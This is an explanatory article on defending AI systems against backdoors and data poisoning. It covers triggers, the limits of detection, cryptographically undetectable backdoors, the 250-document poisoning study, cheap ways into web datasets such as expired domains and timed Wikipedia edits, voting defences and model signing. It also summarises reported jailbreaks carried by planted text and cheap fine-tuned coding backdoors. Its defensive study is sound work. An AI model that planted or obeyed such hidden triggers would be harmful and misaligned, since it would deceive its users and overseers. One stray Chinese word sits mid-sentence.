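# Defending AI systems against backdoors that cannot be found

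## Backdoors, triggers and why they cannot all be found

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that someone planted deliberately and that appears only under a condition they chose. On all other inputs, the model behaves like an honestly trained one, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who embedded a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a particular input sequence.

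*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes language models that continue an English prompt in English unless it contains a certain fixed sequence, in which case they continue in French or German. The sequence is the trigger. Putting this rule into the model is called insertion, and each time the trigger makes the model switch languages is called an activation. This example is harmless, but the same mechanism could make a model write insecure code when there are signs that it is working on government software. That would be a national-security problem, and it is one of the cases that worry Banerjee and Aarne (2026) in *AI Integrity*, a report on the sabotage and subversion of AI systems.

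The trigger can be several short strings scattered through a conversation rather than a single string, or it can be the act of fine-tuning the model (training it further on one's own data). Banerjee and Aarne also describe secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or organization and may need no fixed trigger.

An attacker has several chances to insert a backdoor between the first training data and the machine that finally runs the model:

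- **Pre-training data.** Anyone who can publish text on the web can try this, with no access to the developer. In 2025, by Banerjee and Aarne's account, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 later trained on, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. The attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering.
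- **Post-training data.** These are the smaller sets with which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. Most of them are private, so the attacker usually needs an insider, who can also study the filters.
- **The training run.** Whoever runs the training can alter the code, or merely the random numbers the code draws on.
- **The finished weights.** An attacker can edit the file or swap it for another. Banerjee and Aarne think crude edits are easy to spot, since they leave zeroed weights or a sudden jump in error, and worry more about a swap.
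- **Conversion and hardware.** Models often go through quantization (storage at lower precision, so that they run on smaller machines), and they all end up on chips. Whoever does the converting or designs the chip gets a chance too.

### The counting problem

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of ten tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are $50{,}000^{10}$ such sequences, or about $10^{47}$. A tester who tried a billion every second would need about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years to try them all.

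Nobody tests that way, of course. Testers sample inputs that resemble real use and watch for anything odd, and there the trouble is rarity. If a behaviour occurs on one input in ten million, the chance that a million independent tests all miss it is

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{10^6} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

If a backdoor's trigger turns up by accident in one of every ten million inputs, a service that receives a billion inputs a day will show the behaviour about 100 times a day. A tester would need roughly 30 million tests to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. An attacker who knows the trigger doesn't have to wait for it to turn up by accident and can type it in at any time.

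In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy for this gap between small tests and large deployments. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and they found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. A developer can therefore extrapolate to volumes up to a thousand times larger than the test. This should help with failures that range gradually from common to rare. It is less clear whether it would help with a planted trigger, because the attacker has every reason to make the model behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

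A backdoored model may rarely produce text related to its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a small experiment on a model with a backdoor that responded to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. The experimenters let the model generate text freely 512 times, hoping it would leak something about the trigger. Only one output had anything to do with the backdoor.

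Still, $10^{47}$ overstates the defender's problem in some cases. A backdoor rarely responds to exactly one string. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off the harmful behaviour, so a search can succeed without finding the exact trigger. If the trigger is one token, a defender can try every token in the vocabulary. *TokenScanner* (2026) does this for LoRAs, small add-ons that people download to customise image generators. It caught 96.6% of the backdoored LoRAs and ranked the true trigger among its top five candidates 99.4% of the time, but it also wrongly flagged about 11% of the clean ones.

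The best counter-evidence for language models comes from Microsoft, whose researchers have been working towards a practical scanner for models with published weights. Their method samples text from the suspect model and relies on the model having memorised its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. That is a good result, and it required no prior knowledge of the trigger, but the tests were limited. All 41 backdoors produced a fixed output. On a more variable task, where the backdoor wrote insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%. In the Harry Potter experiment,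 the same sampling idea revealed very little when the trigger was a combination of tone and subject, with no fixed string for the model to memorise.

So detection works where the defender has guessed roughly what kind of backdoor to look for. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this. Outside very small toy settings, no detector can work against every adversary, and any detector that does work relies on some assumption about the adversary, whether or not its designers stated it. The paper adds that detection can succeed in specific scenarios.

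### Six defences against BadBone

An attacker will therefore want a kind of backdoor that the detector's designers did not anticipate. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests six published defences against such a backdoor. It is hidden in a pre-trained image classifier and works only when two conditions are met. The user must first have adapted the classifier to a new task by prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to put around every image. The trigger must then appear in an image. With the trigger alone, the unadapted model gave the attacker's answer 0.10% of the time, the same rate as a clean model. When both conditions were met, the three models built to force one particular answer gave it on 97.6% to 98.9% of triggered images from a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

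Three of the six defences are scanners, which are meant to detect whether a model has a backdoor. The other three are cleaning methods, which modify the model and are meant to destroy any backdoor in it. Yang and colleagues ran the scanners on six backdoored models, two each of ResNet18, ResNet50 and BiT-M-RN50.

| Defence | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | scanner | Anomaly scores of 1.03 to 1.45, under the alarm threshold of 2; all six models passed |
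| ABS | scanner | All six models passed |
| MNTD | scanner | 98% and 100% of its 50 classifiers flagged the two BiT-M-RN50 models; only 2% to 40% flagged the four ResNets |
| NAD | cleaning | On the ResNet50 built to force one answer, the attack still worked on 99.1% of images, while accuracy fell from 91.0% to 81.7% |
| CLP | cleaning | Suppressed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
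| D-BR | cleaning | Left the backdoor in place and cut accuracy to 13.9%, where guessing gives 10% |

(The CLP and D-BR rows come from a single ResNet18.)

The scanners missed the backdoor even though Yang and colleagues ran all three on models that had already gone through prompt learning. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the failures to dormancy: the user scans the download, gets a clean result, and only then customises the model, which activates the backdoor. That would be a real problem in practice, but it can't fully explain failures on models that had already been customised. Neural Cleanse and ABS both try to reconstruct a trigger by working backwards from the model's responses, and apparently nothing they reconstructed looked anomalous enough.

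These results may not apply widely, because the models are image classifiers, the scanners Neural Cleanse and ABS date from 2019, and the attack depends on a victim who uses prompt learning and follows the supplier's instructions for matching old labels to new ones. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. One scanner caught two of the six models. A better scanner might catch the rest, but attackers would presumably then build a backdoor that evades it.

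### A backdoor no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, given a standard assumption from cryptography, this contest does not in general end in the defender's favour.

Their running example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on applications it has set aside, but it cannot check whether the company has kept a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

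The construction uses a digital signature scheme. Such a scheme has two keys. With the secret signing key, its owner can compute a signature for any message. With the public verification key, anyone can check that a signature is valid, but cannot produce a new one, even after seeing many valid examples. The dishonest trainer takes an honest model $h$ and reads each input as three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$, and a stretch $\sigma$ where a signature might sit. The backdoored model $\tilde{h}$ is then

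$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets $y$ to the answer they want, signs $(w, y)$, and writes the signature into $\sigma$. For an $n$-bit signature, this changes at most $n + 1$ bits of the input. Everyone else gets the honest model's answer, because nobody can produce a valid signature without the signing key.

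Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if every feasible (polynomial-time) test that gives the model inputs and reads its outputs does practically no better than chance at telling the backdoored model from the honestly trained one. They assume only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers strongly believe that such functions exist.

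A person who can read the model's weights still cannot find a single input on which the clean and backdoored models differ, but they may well notice that someone has added a signature checker to the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues have separate constructions for white-box undetectability, a stronger property in which even a full reading of the weights does not reveal the backdoor. In these constructions, the dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs rest on more specific assumptions, for instance that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Unlike the signature version, these constructions also let an observer who sees one triggered input next to the original recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

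### What the theorem leaves open

The white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and random weights from a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof does not apply to a pre-trained model, because its weights are fixed and nobody can write down their distribution. The proofs therefore do not show that the language models people download contain backdoors of this kind, or even that they could. These backdoors may also be of limited use to an attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) observe in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor does.

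*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the honest models in that setting must contain obfuscated circuits. Their own construction extends the result to deep networks, and its backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that unlimited computing power would hardly help a detector. However, it requires a first layer of frozen random numbers, and the key lets its holder find pairs of very different inputs that the model maps to nearly the same output, which is quite different from a password that makes a coding assistant write vulnerable code.

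*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) draws the sharpest boundary between backdoors that can be found and those that cannot. It considers backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned training examples, which covers most of the attacks on language models in the research literature. Such a backdoor works only if the training procedure can learn, from examples, the hidden rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was simple, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded. When recovering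 the key amounted to a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

This result helps defenders only to a limited extent because, in the proof, the defender already has a representative sample of labelled triggers. Kaneko says that access to the weights does not provide such a sample, and that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no triggers to learn from and still faces the counting problem. The cryptographic obstacle applies to a different adversary, one who controls the training run or the weights.

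### Counting the harm instead

A defender who cannot promise to find every backdoor can still reduce what a missed one would cost:

**expected harm = chance of insertion × expected activations × damage per activation**

The first factor is the chance that the model in use has a backdoor. The second is the average number of activations over some period if it does, and the third is the average loss per activation.

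In a hypothetical example, a company runs a coding assistant for a year. It estimates a 1% chance of a backdoor, 200 activations if there is one, and $50,000 of damage from each activation. The expected harm is 0.01 × 200 × $50,000 = $100,000.

Provenance, a checkable record of where the data and the model came from, makes a backdoor harder to insert. If it alone lowers the chance of insertion to 0.2%, the expected harm falls to $20,000. Other defences make activation harder, either by keeping triggers from reaching the model or by overriding the hidden behaviour without locating it. If they alone cut activations from 200 to 20, the expected harm falls to $10,000. Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. It reduces the blast radius, which is everything a compromised model could damage. If it alone lowers the damage per activation to $5,000, the expected harm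 also falls to $10,000. With all three in place, the expected harm is 0.002 × 20 × $5,000 = $200.

The last figure is slightly too optimistic because it treats the three improvements as independent, while an attacker who expects only a few activations will save them for the moments that do the most damage. The average also hides how unevenly the losses fall, since in this example 99 companies in 100 lose nothing and one loses $10 million. The 1% is a guess, so the ratios are more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. We can often say that a measure cuts a factor by ten without knowing what the factor was.

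Detection before deployment also helps. A scanner that catches 36 of 41 backdoors cuts the first factor to about an eighth, at least until attackers start testing their backdoors against the same scanner before releasing them.

### Checking a record

Provenance checks mostly avoid the obstacles that detection faces, because they don't require anyone to judge whether a model is malicious. The verifier compares a file's fingerprint with that of the file the developer signed, or repeats a training step to see whether it yields the same numbers as before. Both checks have definite answers that don't depend on how rare the trigger is, so a swapped file fails the comparison however well its backdoor is hidden. This is why Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) against model swaps, rather than relying on behavioural tests.

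Verification covers only what the training record covers. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verified training as an alternative to detection, and their white-box construction shows how it can fail. A client could receive a valid proof that the trainer ran exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still end up with a backdoor, because nobody had checked that the random numbers were genuine. The client would have to supply the randomness or make the trainer prove that it was genuine. Producing such proofs also takes the trainer considerably more computation than the training itself.

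Checking that a model was trained as agreed does not rule out a backdoor, because the agreed data may already have been poisoned. In that case, faithfully repeating the training reproduces the backdoor, and the check passes.

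## The 250-document poisoning experiment and the defence of training data

Until recently, it was unclear how much poisoned data an attacker needs, and researchers expressed the amount as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed 0.1% in a 2024 experiment. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and the number grows with the training data. If an attack's success depended on this share, large models would be fairly safe because they train on so much data.

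Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget, so the培训 data ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

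The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary. To test whether a model had learned the backdoor, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. A rise of 50 means that the text is visibly broken.

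The rise in perplexity exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Small and large models also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the smallest and the largest model's training text was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \times 10^9} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

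The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text per poisoned document as the smallest, and it learned the backdoor just as well. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to backdoor the largest model as effectively as 250 did the smallest.

Spot checks are nearly useless against so few documents. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest corpus holds roughly 155 million documents. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

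Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They trained a half-trained copy of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs, but the backdoor was similarly successful after the same number of poisoned examples. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset.

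The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can change with the training settings, so 250 is not a fixed threshold. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate (how far each example moves the weights) sixteenfold in the GPT-3.5 runs, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20.

### How far the result reaches

Producing gibberish after a fixed string is about the simplest behaviour one could plant. In its summary of the work, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code only in certain kinds of project might well need more documents. Souly and colleagues leave open whether it would, and whether the number would then grow with the size of the model.

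The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. That seems reasonable, because the number of poisoned samples needed stayed flat while the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold, but it is an extrapolation.

Developers also train models further between pre-training and release. To imitate these later stages, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on German questions with English answers. The success rate of the language switch fell almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is encouraging because the defender apparently didn't need to know the trigger, but they did need to know which behaviour to correct. A defender who doesn't suspect a language switch has no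 reason to train against one. However, the earlier paper *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors in larger models were more likely to survive safety training, although these backdoors had been inserted after pre-training. Souly and colleagues accordingly don't claim to have shown a complete attack, from a web page to a finished assistant.

The 250 documents must reach the model, so if a developer's filters discard 99% of what the attacker publishes, the attacker has to publish 25,000. A filter for text quality would probably catch documents that end in hundreds of random tokens, but it would have more trouble with poison that looks like ordinary writing. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes fine-tuning data made to instil a fondness for some target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. The experimenters removed every sample that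 mentioned the target, and the data still worked on models from several families, including GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3. The fondness had no trigger, so this isn't quite a backdoor in the usual sense, but the result suggests that developers can't rely on finding poison by searching for its subject.

### Two cheap routes into a dataset

A provenance check, unlike a filter, only compares the training data with an earlier record of it. Most large public datasets lacked this check in 2023. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could exploit the gap cheaply.

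A split-view attack changes content after a dataset's maintainers have indexed it. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites. Some of those sites' domains have since expired, and whoever buys one can serve any image to all later downloaders, who will pair it with the old caption.

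Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each by buying domains for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. In a local simulation, they replaced only 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, all from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The resulting model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wished in 60% of cases. A variant meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene worked more than 90% of the time.

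To find out whether anybody still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and monitored the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message instead. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, blocks this attack because nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash. The maintainer publishes a hash beside each address. The downloader then computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if the two hashes differ. The maintainers of six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the tool that made about three quarters of the requests.

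The protection is complete against this attack, but it discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in Google's 2018 Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as a site resizing or re-encoding its pictures. A strict check discards them too, leaving a third of the dataset. Some fingerprints ignore small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match one.

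The frontrunning attack requires no purchase. Wikipedia forbids crawlers and instead offers snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which it starts making on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot process reaches a page before a bad edit is reverted, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. The process visits articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour. From 18 months of edit records, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure 25.3%. They did not carry out the attack, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures, but an attacker who needs only 250 documents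 does not have to reach them.

Wikipedia could randomise the order of the snapshot. If the process takes 24 hours and a malicious edit survives for 2.5 hours on average, the chance that the edit is live at the crucial moment is

$$\frac{2.5}{24} \approx 10\%.$$

It could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators catch about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the surviving vandalism by a factor of five. Either measure makes the attack several times as much work but doesn't rule it out. If one edit in ten survives, someone who wants 250 poisoned articles has to make about 2,500 edits without attracting attention. Neither measure helps against an edit that moderators read and consider harmless.

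### Documents that were poisoned before anyone recorded them

All these defences assume that a clean version existed at some point, but the attacker in the 250-document experiment only has to publish new pages that are poisoned from the start and wait for a crawler. The crawler computes and stores the hash of the poisoned page, and every unaltered copy then passes the check. The hash proves only that the page hasn't changed since the crawler recorded it.

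Most of the text that language models learn from is of this kind. Carlini and colleagues discuss Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and conclude that neither of their fixes would work for it. It has no trusted earlier copy and no moderators, and web pages change so much for ordinary reasons that a large change is not evidence of tampering. They suggest that a developer might accept content only if it appears on many different websites. This would force an attacker to run many sites, but it would also exclude anything published on only one site, which must include much of the writing worth learning from.

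A developer could train only on sources with some editorial control. How much data this would exclude depends on how strict the standard is, but a very strict one looks impractical. Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile, a well-known public training corpus. Cutting a corpus of 260 billion tokens to 1.5% would leave 3.9 billion, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model of about 200 million parameters instead of 13 billion. A patient attacker could still poison the data, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. Licensed books and newspapers would add tokens, but they cost money and most of the web would still be excluded.

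A record of the data is more useful against attackers inside the developer's systems. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author labels a rough research note, proposes that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training. An employee or intruder could then no longer add documents after filtering, and would have to get any poison through the same filters as the rest of the data. The company could also keep the data and consult it when auditing the finished model. If a backdoor were found, the company could presumably trace the documents responsible and check what else came from the same source. An outsider would still need a separate kind of proof to confirm that the company used the data it lists.

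### The report about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny the Liberator's text in public code repositories poisoned DeepSeek R1 and made the guardrail bypass possible. Their only cited source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a February 2025 post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), so their evidence comes from the person who says he carried out the attack.

For this explanation to hold, R1 would have to have trained on the text, and that training would have to be what made the bypass work. A jailbreak can also work because the prompt is persuasive, regardless of the model's training data. Or planted text can reach the model through a search tool while it is answering, without having been in its training data. The Stack, a technology news site, reported Pliny's claim to have broken the guardrails of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with eleven words. By his account, the model's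 search tool fetched instructions that he had put on the internet months earlier. A user would see much the same thing whether the text came from training or search, because the guardrails would fail after a short phrase.

Switching off the search tool would rule out that explanation. Distinguishing between the other two would require finding the text in R1's training data or, better, retraining the model without it. Outsiders can't do either, because DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data. The 250-document result makes Pliny's account more believable than it would have seemed a few years ago. The account is plausible but has not been independently confirmed, so it shouldn't count as the first proven case of poisoning in the wild.

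### Outvoting the poison

If some poisoned documents get through, the developer can still arrange the training so that each document influences only a small part of the system. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) shows how to do this for classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels.

One defence against poisoning splits the training data into $k$ groups and trains a separate model on each. A simple rule assigns each example to a group using a number computed from that example alone, so adding a new example can't move others into different groups. Training uses a fixed order and fixed random seeds, so the same group always produces the same model. All $k$ models vote on each input, and the method outputs the label with the most votes.

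Now let an attacker insert one document. It lands in one group and affects one model, so it changes at most one vote. The worst it can do is take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then after $r$ inserted documents the winner is still ahead as long as

$$n_1 - r > n_2 + r, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}.$$

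If 800 of 1,000 models vote for one label, 150 for another and 50 for the rest, the leading label is ahead by 650 votes. After 325 inserted documents, the worst possible result is a tie at 475 votes each. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed list, so the guarantee covers 325 documents if that is the original winner and 324 if it isn't. Deleting a document counts as one change, just as inserting one does. Altering a document counts as two, because the old version leaves one group and the new version may enter another, so the guarantee covers 162 alterations.

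This argument holds for every input separately, so it also covers inputs that contain a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the one assumption needed for backdoors, which is that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. Under that assumption, an attacker can't change the answer without inserting more documents than the guarantee covers.

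The argument also works in reverse, so a defender who has only the possibly poisoned models can use it. If the models vote 800 to 150 on an input, no set of 324 inserted documents can have changed the answer from what clean data would have produced. The defender can check this from the votes while the system is running and send inputs with close votes to a person.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions for which the vote is still provably correct on at least half of the test images.

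| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
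| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The results on digits are impressive. With 3,000 models, each is trained on only 20 images on average and is wrong half the time, but their combined prediction is right 93% of the time and withstands about 500 poisoned images. The results on photographs are weaker. The guarantee covers only nine poisoned images, or 0.018% of the training set, and the developer has to accept 70% accuracy to get it.

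The guarantee can never exceed $k/2$, so a large guarantee requires many models. But adding models leaves less training data for each one. When the models have too little data, they agree less often, and the gap in votes that the guarantee depends on shrinks. On photographs, 250 models therefore have lower accuracy and a smaller guarantee than 50. With 1,000 models, the vote is wrong more often than right, and half of the images have no guarantee.

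Levine and Feizi also have a variant that shows how much of the loss comes from this shortage of data. In it, an attacker can change labels but not images, so every model can learn from all the images and only the labels have to be divided. With 1,000 models, accuracy on the photographs rises from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the vote survives 392 changed labels. But an attacker who publishes web pages writes the documents, so the variant's assumption does not hold.

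*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantees somewhat by letting each example contribute to several models in a controlled way. There may be little room for further improvement. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, the original method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models need as few examples as possible to learn. A rough calculation suggests why data efficiency is so important. If one model needs $m$ examples to be any good, $N$ examples are enough for $N/m$ models, and the vote can survive at most half that many insertions.

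### Why voting is hard to apply to language models

To survive 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, even if the unpoisoned models always agreed. Suppose the developer of the 13-billion-parameter model splits its 260 billion tokens among 1,000 models, to leave room for disagreement. Each gets 260 million tokens, which at the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter suits a model of 13 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained. The developer could instead give each model 13 billion parameters, but then each would have very little training data for its size, and every answer would take 1,000 times as much computation. Much of a large language model's usefulness comes from learning from all the data at once, which this method prevents.

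Free text also leads to close votes. A classifier chooses among a few labels, and usually only one is right, while a sentence can often continue in several equally good ways. If the 1,000 models vote token by token and split 300 to 290 on one token, the guarantee for that token covers at most five documents. Since a different word can lead to a different answer, the guarantee for a whole passage is only as large as the one for its closest vote. These drawbacks are probably enough reason for developers to keep pre-training one model on all the data.

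The developer might avoid some of this difficulty by assigning whole websites to groups, because the guarantee is measured in whatever unit the developer sorts. An attacker with 250 pages on one site could then change only one vote, and would have to acquire many sites to change more. This would require a reliable record of which site each text came from, so provenance and voting would reinforce each other. The prices that Carlini and colleagues found for expired domains suggest that the attacker could still afford a fair number of sites. The models would also still be as short of training data as before.

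Voting looks more practical after pre-training, for a narrow job such as deciding whether a request is harmful. The fine-tuning attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed up to 90 examples, so a defender would want somewhat more than 180 models. With 200 models and 100,000 training examples, each model would get 500, which may be enough to adapt a pre-trained model. However, all of the voters would start from the same pre-trained model, and if it has a backdoor, they can all inherit it and give the attacker's answer. Anyone who can modify published weights can plant such a backdoor with little effort and without poisoning any documents.

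## Signed model files and the copies people run

An attacker can plant a backdoor in published weights by downloading an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may copy), fine-tuning it on a few examples of the behaviour they want, and uploading the result under a plausible name.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed in 2026 how little effort backdooring a model can take. Digital Trends reports that she first fine-tuned a model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when it was told not to. She then tried to add a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

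This is a single demonstration, and Digital Trends took the story from The Register. The article gives no model name, trigger or success rate, so it's hard to know what "reliably" means or whether the flaw appeared only under a chosen condition. A similar experiment makes the result more believable. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher at that security firm fine-tuned a backdoor into five open-weight models of different designs. The models added a potentially malicious payload whenever they edited a Linux kernel file, but behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. Both researchers work for companies that sell security, and neither result shows that anyone has done this to real users. According to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), there was no public evidence in July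 2026 that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that this threat has a well-known solution. The post points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it can't harm people who insist on the original release. That is correct, but it assumes that users can recognise the original and are running it.

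### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

Signatures take care of recognising the original. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for them in 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and with the public log that its designers recommend, the process has five steps:

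1. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens).
2. The publisher lists all the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. A signing program signs the manifest with a private key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The program records the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
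5. Whoever downloads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature on the manifest.

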